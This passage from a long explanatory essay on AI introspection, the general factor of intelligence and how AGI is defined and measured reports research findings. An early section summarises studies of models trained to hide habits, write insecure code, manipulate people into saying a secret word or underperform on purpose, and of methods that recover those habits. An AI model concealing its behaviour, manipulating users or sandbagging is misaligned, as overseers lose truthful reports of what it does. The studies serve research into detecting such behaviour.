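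These results are compatible with Binder and colleagues' findings. A model can compute its next word on the spot, but how often it lies is a pattern across thousands of conversations. Similarly, people can check what they would order from a menu by imagining it, but to find out how often they interrupt others, they would do better to ask a friend.

### Describing habits learned in training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples that showed a behavior but never described it, then asked the models about themselves. A model trained to choose gambles over safe rewards described itself as fond of risk, and one trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure.

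Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with freely available models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They counted 100% of answers as self-aware for risky choices and at least 82% for insecure code. In a third setting, the models learned to manipulate people into saying a secret word, and 56% to 72% of their answers reflected this.

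Adding one fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activations could produce nearly the same self-descriptions. A general push towards risk might therefore make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without the model examining its own choices. The self-description would still be true, and would still change if the habit changed. The pattern was also specific to risk, and did little to make models describe their code as insecure.

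Models often fail to describe their habits without help. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that some models with trained-in habits mentioned them less than 10% of the time. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on hundreds of versions of one model with known habits. When they attached it to 56 other versions that had hidden habits and had been trained not to confess them, 50 gave at least one correct description. With the adapter, models that did not deliberately underperform also falsely claimed to in 15.8% of answers. The models evidently contained information about their habits but needed the adapter to put it into words.

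### Inserting a concept and asking about it

A model's true self-description could be a lucky guess or a fact it picked up in training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to rule out both by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its report changed too. He obtained a pattern for a concept such as "dust" by recording a Claude model's activations when it was asked about that word and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

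With the injection at the best strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, it reported none in 100 trials. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so the model could not have inferred the injection by reading its own answer. Injecting the same patterns did not make it say yes to unrelated questions. But the ability depended heavily on the prompt. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

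Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with freely available models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found some evidence of introspection after many controls, but a model could detect that a concept had been injected and still name the wrong one.

Singh and colleagues doubt that the models recognize injections specifically. They added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged but used a prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called this an injected thought. That alone proves little, because their only other option was to report nothing. But when the researchers added "manipulated text" as an option, the models still could not distinguish it from an injected thought. They may have been detecting that something was unusual without identifying its source.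 Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models used in Lindsey's study.

Some tests of introspection ask a model which sentence in a list the researchers disturbed, and the answer may be easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple probe to find the disturbed sentence among nine. Early in a model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, no better than guessing. By the end of training, the model had reached 89.6%. Even before training, when the model's weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. A disturbance leaves an obvious trace, so reporting its location does not show that a model can inspect the rest of its processing.

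### Why a fluent self-report is weak evidence

Language models' training text is full of diaries, novels and interviews in which people describe their thoughts, so a model can produce a convincing description of an inner life whether or not it has one. Lindsey calls this "a playbook for acting like introspective agents". In some trials Claude described an injected thought as intrusive or emotional, but he could verify only that it had noticed and named the concept. Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) reports that he avoids the term "self-awareness", and his paper sets aside the question of subjective experience.

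Denials are just as hard to interpret, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model that almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its inner layers carried a clear signal of the injection. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The document could hardly have told the model which trials contained an injection, so it seems to have made the model more willing to report a signal that was already there.

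In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed testing for consciousness in an AI that had never learned how people talk about it. If such a system still raised questions about its inner life, its words would be much better evidence of consciousness than the same words from a system that had learned them from people. Leading language models could not take this test, because their training text contains too much discussion of consciousness to remove easily.

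People's reports about themselves can be unreliable too. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left, but said they had chosen for quality. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Psychologists call such sincere but false explanations confabulation.

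In another study in the same paper, people judged a job applicant and said which details had influenced them. Their accounts were mostly wrong and closely matched the guesses of outsiders. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with shared theories about why anyone would act that way. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar in language models, whose descriptions of themselves were mostly descriptions of AI systems in general.

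People can also defend choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed some of them the other photograph. Most didn't notice and explained why they had chosen the face they were given. Lindsey did something similar to Claude Opus 4.1 by inserting the word "bread" as its answer where it made no sense. The model normally called this an accident, but when he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it tended to accept the answer as intended. The model was apparently checking the answer against its earlier activations, a kind of check that many of Johansson and Hall's participants did not make, but altering those activations could lead it to accept an answer it had not produced.

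People run hospitals and learn new trades despite often being wrong about why they do things, so human-level generality can't require accurate introspection about reasons. Misjudging one's abilities is a more serious handicap. A surgeon can operate safely even if she misremembers why she chose medicine, but not if she is 73% sure that an operation will succeed when such operations succeed 35% of the time.

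## One general ability or a profile of many

Judging one's own limits is one of many abilities, and a machine can be good at some and very bad at others. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about why, and some researchers now apply their statistical methods to language models.

### Where the general factor comes from

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every collection of mental tests they tried. Suppose a thousand adults take four tests and their scores correlate as in this invented table.

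| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Factor analysis is a way to reproduce such a table of correlations from a small number of hidden quantities. Here one is enough. Each test has a loading, which measures how closely its scores follow the hidden quantity. The loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for shape puzzles and 0.5 for digit recall. The correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. For vocabulary and arithmetic, that is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, which matches the table. Psychologists call this hidden quantity the general factor, or *g*.

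The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in people's scores on that test that the factor accounts for. The four squares average about 0.44, so the factor accounts for about 44% of the variation across the four tests. For real people the figure is usually 40% to 50%, as Ilić and Gignac note in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023).

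This makes *g* useful for prediction. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably be better than average at arithmetic. *g* also helps predict school results and job performance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). It depends little on the choice of tests, since the general factors from different test collections correlate at more than 0.95. But more than half of the differences in the invented table have causes other than *g*, so plenty of people in it will be good with words and bad with numbers.

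The factor also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. If everyone gained 20 points on every test, no correlation would change. Researchers have found a general factor in dogs and deer, so Ilić and Gignac treat it as something weak AI systems can have as well as strong ones.

### Several explanations for one table

Spearman thought *g* reflected a kind of mental energy that people have in different amounts. Krakauer separates the claim that test scores correlate in a way that a single number can summarise from the claim that a single mental capacity causes the correlations. Hardly anyone disputes the first, but there are at least three rival explanations to the second.

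Godfrey Thomson proposed the first in 1916. Suppose the mind has 10,000 small, unrelated processes and each test draws on a random selection of them. If vocabulary uses 6,400 and arithmetic uses 4,900, they will share about 3,136 by chance, and their scores will correlate at

*3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56.*

If shape puzzles use 3,600 processes and digit recall uses 2,500, the same calculation gives every other number in the table. This mind has no general ability, but its test scores look exactly as if it had one.

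Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that abilities help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more words, and a child who knows more words reads better. If two abilities start out unrelated and vary equally between children, and each then gains half of the other's starting level, they end up correlated at 0.8, even though there was no general ability at the start.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, is closer to Thomson's. It proposes that different tests use some of the same processes, especially those that control attention. A weakness in one of these processes can hold a person back on many tests, even if their more specialised skills are strong.

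The correlations do not show which explanation of *g* is right, and even the best explanation would be about differences between people. A population of identical copies of one person would have no general factor, because the copies would not differ, yet each would be as intelligent as the original. So *g* is not a part of anyone's mind in the way that a memory is, and finding a general factor across many AI models does not show that any one of them contains a general reasoning mechanism.

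### The general factor in language models

To look for such a factor, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 models in a public repository, leaving 591. Scores on their 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning were all positively correlated with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar analysis of 156 models, and Krakauer analysed 19 models with scores on all five of his chosen benchmarks.

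| Study | Models | Tests | Differences due to one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The last figure is not directly comparable with the others because Krakauer used principal component analysis, which also counts some of the variation specific to individual tests. For the invented table above, that method would give 57%, while factor analysis gives 44%. Still, the general factor seems to be stronger in models than in people.

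The tests partly explain why these correlations are so strong. Three of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests were mixtures of exam questions with such similar demands that their scores correlated at 0.98 or more, and none of the 12 tested spatial ability. Models also don't get tired, so their tests can have hundreds of questions, which reduces the random error that weakens correlations between human tests. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

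A more serious objection is that the factor could exist simply because some models are bigger than others. If a company trains a small, a medium and a large model on the same text, the large one will probably do best on nearly every task. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of adjustable values correlated at 0.54 with its general score, and that most of the gain came below about 10 billion values. They estimate that size accounts for about a quarter of the differences in general ability. They had no data on the amount or quality of each model's training text, which could account for much of the rest.

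Progress over time has the same effect, because later models tend to beat earlier ones at everything. When Krakauer removed the part of each score that a model's release date could predict, the general component fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time doesn't fully explain it. But his correction doesn't remove the differences between large and small models released on the same day, and it can't remove the effects of training on much the same internet text.

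The factor can still be real, but this undermines the inference that it reflects a single ability inside the models. Rival explanations raise the same doubt about people, whose scores may also rise together because of good schools or good health.

Krakauer goes further and argues that the factor is weakening as companies specialise. One component accounted for 92% of the differences among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. Each figure rests on only seven models, so the fall may be due to chance. He also removed the general component and found that the remaining scores mostly correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average. He takes this as a sign that improving one ability weakens another. But all five benchmarks contributed about equally to the component, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to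 roughly zero, which would by itself produce an average correlation of about −0.25.

The strength of the general factor is a poor measure of progress towards AGI. If every model could do every task perfectly, they would all get the same scores and the factor would vanish.

### Ten abilities and one score

Most psychologists who study test scores now use a hierarchy of abilities instead of a single factor. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory combines Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallised ability, which his student John Horn extended, with John Carroll's 1993 reanalysis of more than 400 sets of test results. The theory groups dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of digits, under roughly 16 broad ones, such as short-term memory. Carroll put the general factor, *g*, at the top, though Horn never accepted that it existed.

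Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned this theory into a test for machines. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They took ten abilities from CHC, left out physical skills, and divided each ability into narrower ones with example tasks. Each of the ten is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

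| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Most of the tasks are ordinary. One knowledge question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and one storage task is to summarize the end of a novel that the user shared yesterday. GPT-5 lost six marks for retrieval, four of them because it often made things up.

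These figures are from 2025, and in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. Models have improved since. Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores rose from 150 for GPT-5 to about 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but we can't tell from a single index which of the ten abilities improved. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning, which suggests that a current model would earn a higher mark for reasoning. But even full marks for reasoning would have raised GPT-5's total by only three points, to 60%.

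GPT-5's jagged profile is compatible with the strong general factor in models, because the factor compares models with one another, while the profile compares one model with people. If every model is excellent at mathematics and has no lasting memory, the better models can still be better at nearly everything the researchers test. A test on which every model scores zero cannot be included in the factor analysis, because its scores don't vary. The studies in the previous table could therefore find a strong general factor even if their models had nothing like a person's range.

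### Whether strength can make up for weakness

Adding up the ten marks allows full marks for mathematics to cancel out a zero for memory. In people this rarely causes trouble, because someone at the top of one scale is seldom at the very bottom of another. In a machine it can hide a complete failure. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten marks and takes the tenth root, is far less forgiving:

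*(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)*<sup>*1/10*</sup> *= 0*

GPT-5 has no general ability by this measure, because it scored zero for memory storage. If it earned a single mark there, its geometric mean would jump from zero to about 49%, while its ordinary total would rise only from 57% to 58%. This sensitivity makes the geometric mean hard to use, because testers will often disagree about whether a system deserves a zero or a very low score.

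Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on a family of averages:

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> *= [ (s*<sub>*1*</sub><sup>*p*</sup> *+ … + s*<sub>*10*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>*) / 10 ]*<sup>*1/p*</sup>

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>10</sub> are the marks, and *p* sets how much a high mark can make up for a low one. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low marks pull down even more. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7%, and GPT-5, whose total he takes as 58% instead of the published 57%, gets 24%.

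Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down, and so reports GPT-5's geometric mean as 16% when the exact value is 0. A replacement a thousand times larger would still be tiny, but it would double the 16% and add about five points to the 24%. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where its best version scored about 18%. This is weak support, since there is no reason to expect a percentage of puzzles solved to match an average of ten abilities.

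Fourati's measure reflects a severe weakness that the total can hide. A system with full marks on nine abilities and a zero for memory storage would score 90% in total but about 38% by Fourati's formula. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same 90% example to warn that their total can mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits badly with a score that adds the parts up.

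Henry Molaison was rather like that system after an operation for epilepsy in 1953. The operation left him almost unable to form new memories of facts and events, but his IQ was above average and he could hold a conversation. With practice he also learned to trace a star while looking in a mirror, though he did not remember practising. It would be absurd to score his intelligence as zero, but he could not live alone, which nobody would have guessed from his IQ.

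How much one ability can make up for another depends on what someone needs to do. A deaf translator can be superb at translating novels but can't interpret a phone call. Combining abilities into a single score means fixing this trade-off in advance for every purpose, and neither adding nor multiplying the separate scores is right for all of them.

A system can also use a strength to make up for a missing ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". Their main example is keeping a huge amount of text in a model's context to compensate for its lack of lasting memory. This is expensive and fails when a job takes weeks. Another is searching the internet to avoid made-up facts. Such workarounds can hide a weakness and still earn marks. For example, a model with saved notes could pass the storage task of recalling yesterday's grocery list, if the test allows a harness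 that keeps the notes.

### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

If someone can repeat nine digits backwards, psychologists infer that they have a good working memory and will probably cope well with complicated instructions. A language model has the digits in its context and may copy them in reverse, so a perfect score would not support the same inference.

Psychologists have a name for the property that is in doubt here. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

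*P(score | ability, group A) = P(score | ability, group B)*

An arithmetic test written in English doesn't measure the same ability in two groups if one speaks English and the other is still learning it. A low score may reflect poor arithmetic in the first group and poor English in the second. The problem is much harder when the two groups are people and machines, because it isn't obvious what "the same ability" would be.

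One sign of invariance is that the tests group together in the same way in both populations. Ilić and Gignac sorted their 12 tests into four CHC abilities and fitted a statistical model in which these abilities shared a general factor, as they would in people. The fitted model gave two of the abilities a negative variance, which is impossible. They instead found the general factor and one combined ability for reading and knowledge. This suggests that human categories may not carry over to AI models. But two of the three tests of fluid reasoning were really about mathematics, so the choice of tests may explain the result.

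*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) warns of an "ascription fallacy", the mistake of concluding that a machine must have a human ability because it produces the same results as humans. The paper criticises claims about Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its makers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues gave ordinary language models a description of how one of the experiments worked. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, without its special training.

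This shows that predicting human behaviour is not good evidence of a human-like method, though it doesn't prove that Centaur's method is different. Whether the method is human-like matters less when a score only reports what a system can do than when a tester uses a few tasks to predict performance on others, as human intelligence tests do. Those predictions rely on correlations that psychologists found in people, and testers have to check them again for machines.

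### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out a Google DeepMind framework that does not combine scores into a total. It also has ten abilities, which it calls faculties, but the list is different. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Mathematics and reading, which gave GPT-5 20 of its 57 points, are not separate faculties here. Neither is speed, which Burnell and colleagues would measure separately because it depends partly on hardware. Two careful groups drew up quite different lists from research on the human mind, so a total based on either list partly reflects how that group divided up the abilities.

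The framework has three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions that have never been public.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system beats.

The second step solves part of the invariance problem, since people and machines take the same test under the same conditions. It also changes the question about workarounds, because Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools. They would do so because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and customers use the whole system. They admit that this can spoil a test. For example, a history quiz no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet for dates.

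Some abilities have no human counterpart. A language model receives text without seeing or hearing it. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They expect future systems to have abilities that fit none of the ten faculties.

The framework is still a plan, and its published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Few good tests exist for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, so Google launched a public competition to create some (Burnell and Kelly, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, 2026).

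The framework's most natural pass mark, beating the median person on all ten faculties, is also stricter than it looks, because few people are above the median on everything. If scores on the ten faculties followed bell curves and each pair correlated at 0.5, about the usual figure for mental tests, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all of them. Burnell and colleagues say a system that meets this standard matches at least half of the human sample, but that is true only of each faculty taken separately.

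## Choosing the human to compare with

Suppose a program translates Finnish contracts into English as well as an average professional translator does. It beats nearly everyone on Earth, because few people read Finnish, but the best translators still beat it. Whether it has reached human level depends on four choices:

- which people to compare it with
- which tasks to set
- what conditions both sides work under, including time, tools, practice and pay
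- how to combine the scores

The phrase "human-level intelligence" has a definite meaning once someone has made the four choices, but people who announce that a machine has reached human level often have not made all four. Majumdar argues that the phrase cannot define anything, because people differ so much in culture, education and access to tools, which goes too far.

### From the volunteer to the whole society

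An untrained volunteer is a good standard for a test of learning, such as ARC-AGI-3, whose human players had never seen the games, but a poor one for skilled work. Someone with no medical training does little better than guessing when reading a chest X-ray, so a program could beat that person and still be dangerous.

Burnell and colleagues would compare machines with adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, because real-world tasks often depend on formal education. This excludes a large share of the world's adults. Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher bar by using a well-educated adult. Their sample questions cover the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the aims of the Congress of Vienna. They say they want abilities that well-educated people often have, not everything such people know collectively. But few historians could describe the molecule, and many chemists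 would struggle with the Congress, so their adult is partly a composite of several people.

The standard set by the best individual depends on how many people take the test. On an IQ scale, where the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, the best of ten random adults will score about 123 on average, and the best of 1,000 about 149. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile for their top profile, partly because it is hard to estimate how uncertain a maximum is.

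Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) quotes David Krueger, who runs the organisation Evitable, saying that AGI will be "able to do anything a human can". This could mean anything a typical person can do, or anything at least one person can do. The second reading covers all of surgery, law and violin-making. A whole profession or society can do far more than any of its members. Anyone comparing a machine with a society also has to specify how many copies of the machine may take part, since a society has millions of members working at once.

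### Levels of AGI

The best-known scale for comparing machines with skilled people comes from Google DeepMind. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system's performance on five levels and separately classifies it as narrow or general.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
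| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold |

A general system qualifies for a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI because it was Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks.

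The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. For example, a machine's written English is compared with that of literate, fluent speakers. This is sensible for a single task, but across many tasks it means a Competent AGI would have to match the median lawyer at law, the median programmer at programming and the median translator at translation. Even this second-lowest level therefore requires a broader range of skill than any person has.

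The scale also doesn't specify who counts as skilled. The median tournament chess player is far stronger than the median person who knows how the pieces move. Although the definition says only "most" tasks, Morris and colleagues suspect that the right share is very high. They don't set it at 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

### The typical adult on every ability

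The required share of tasks makes an enormous difference. Suppose there are ten abilities and half of all adults reach the median on each. If the abilities were independent, the share of adults who reached it on all ten would be

*(1/2)*<sup>*10*</sup> *= 1/1,024*

But real abilities are correlated. Assume again that scores follow bell curves and that every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5. We can build such scores by giving each person eleven independent random numbers from the same bell curve, one for each ability and one for a general handicap:

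*score on an ability = number for that ability − handicap*

Any two of a person's scores share the handicap, which supplies half the variation in each, so they correlate at 0.5. The median score is zero, so a person beats the median on an ability when the number for that ability is larger than the handicap. A person beats the median on all ten abilities when the handicap is the smallest of the eleven numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

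The handicap is also equally likely to be the second smallest, the third smallest and so on, so the number of abilities on which someone beats the median is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. The results for looser rules follow from this.

| Requirement | Share of adults who meet it |
|---|---|
| Above the median on at least 6 of 10 | 45% |
| Above the median on at least 8 of 10 | 27% |
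| Above the median on all 10 | 9% |
| Above the 90th percentile on all 10 | about 0.16% |

A test that requires a machine to match the typical adult on everything demands more than most adults can do. There is still a reason to want a machine that passes. A person who is bad with numbers can choose a job that hardly uses them, but a company that sells one machine to everyone can't choose its customers' tasks.

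### Comparing jobs instead of minds

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it more loosely as "generally smarter than humans". The second description compares intelligence rather than work, so a machine could satisfy one without the other.

The charter compares the machine with whoever does each job now, which means with a workforce of specialists. Only tasks that people will pay for count, which excludes comforting a friend or raising one's own children, however much intelligence these take. The mix of work also changes over time. Most American workers farmed in 1800, so autonomous farm machines that could not read might have met the definition then. And when a machine takes over a task, the price of that task often falls, which reduces its share of economically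 valuable work.

The word "most" is ambiguous too. An economy might have six carers who earn $20,000 each, three drivers who earn $30,000 each and one surgeon who earns $300,000. A machine that outperforms people only at surgery would then cover 59% of the work measured by pay, but just a third of the occupations and a tenth of the workers.

Matching a person's abilities is also different from replacing that person at work. If a country requires its judges to be human, a machine could be an excellent judge and never hear a case there. Morris and colleagues therefore want definitions to depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it. Conversely, a dishwasher can replace a person's work with almost none of the person's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the issue by aiming at "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and do not offer their score as a forecast of automation.

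The economic definition is more useful than any list of mental abilities for predicting wages or unemployment, but much less suited to deciding whether a machine thinks as broadly as a person. A test that Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, has the same weakness. Most people would fail it, and a gambler might pass through luck. In Scienceline's article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls a similar test misguided as a definition of human-level intelligence.

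The new principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 give more space to present-day concerns than the company's 2018 charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### Time, tools, practice and pay

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research tasks. When both had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, but in this comparison the time limit determined whether the humans or the AI scored higher.

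Differences in practice can also skew the comparison. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people beat language models at sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better (recounted in Millière and Rathkopf, *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, 2026).

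In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that a comparison of learning speed also requires both sides to reach the same level of skill. If one pupil scores 60% after ten hours of lessons and another scores 90% after forty, we can't tell who learns faster without knowing when the second pupil reached 60%.

*H-ARC* (2024), the online study in which people averaged 64% on ARC puzzles, cautions that its averages describe Amazon Mechanical Turk workers at a particular rate of pay. People might have done better if they were paid only for right answers, or worse under more time pressure.

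Which tools the human should have depends on what the comparison is for. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety technology, because that is the realistic alternative.

In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players 10–0 at the strategy game StarCraft II. It could take in the whole visible map at once, whereas people have to move a camera around. One of the professionals then beat a version that also had to move the camera, but that version had trained for only a week, so the match did not isolate the camera's effect. Canaan and Togelius (2019) conclude in *Leveling the Playing Field* that no way of comparing people and AI on a game is completely fair. This is probably true, but an imperfect comparison can still be informative if the researchers explain what each side could see and do.

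In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 studies that measured human performance for comparison with AI models. They concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support reliable claims about the difference, including claims of "superhuman" performance. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* describes similar problems in machine-learning research, where some papers omit how many people took part or how expert they were. It also notes that people, unlike algorithms, tire over a long series of trials.

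A small sample can make a comparison almost meaningless. Suppose five people average 60% on a test, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The usual 95% confidence interval for the average of the population they were drawn from runs from about 35% to 85%, so a model that scores 80% may be well above the human average or slightly below it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use.

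### Whose results fill the sample

Psychologists have long drawn conclusions about people in general by studying people from a small part of the world. Jeffrey Arnett found in 2008 that 96% of the participants in studies published in six leading American psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which had about 12% of the world's population. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and colleagues called such participants WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and showed that they are often unusual.

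Even perception varies between groups of people. In a 1960s study of the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of Fodor's examples, American students saw the two lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari hardly experienced the illusion. A machine that was immune to it would seem inhuman compared with the students, though not with the foragers.

Schooling also affects how people do on reasoning tests. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told farmers in Central Asia that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. When he asked what colour the bears there are, some farmers with no schooling declined to answer because they had never been there. They may have been able to reason but unwilling to accept a stranger's premises without question, as school teaches people to do.

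The standard also shifts over time. James Flynn showed in 1984 that Americans' average IQ performance rose by about 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Someone average in 1932 would have scored about 86 by 1978 standards, below roughly four fifths of the population. A machine that reached the human median in one decade could therefore fall below it in the next without changing.

Sampling more widely is the obvious remedy, but if a test relies on habits that schools teach, adding people who never went to school will lower the human average and make the machine look better. Researchers need to check that the test measures the same ability in every group before they pool the results.

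### What a test lets people and machines show

Babies apparently expect unsupported objects to fall, even though they drop their toys as if they didn't. When psychologists staged puppet shows for them, babies looked longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Their poor control of their hands seems to have hidden this expectation. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone uses this case to explain the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what someone knows or is able to do, and performance, which is what they actually do on a given occasion.

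Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He picked up some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the underlying ability to learn language.

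Firestone wants the same care in comparisons with machines, and he describes several cases from image recognition. In one, people make mistakes similar to a program's, even though the program's mistakes look like proof that it sees nothing like we do. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a program call a cat a dog. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would fool programs even through a model of the human retina. These changes gave the cats doglike features that people could see, and people who glimpsed the altered cats briefly tended to call them dogs too.

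Researchers can also test people under a machine's limitations. Some programs confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "grey bars on a swirl". Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone found that people who had to choose from the programs' labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

In other cases a fair test has to use different materials for people and programs. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but they suddenly fail when the patch gets slightly smaller. Programs seemed to get worse gradually, but their accuracy also fell sharply when another team used patches chosen to suit the programs.

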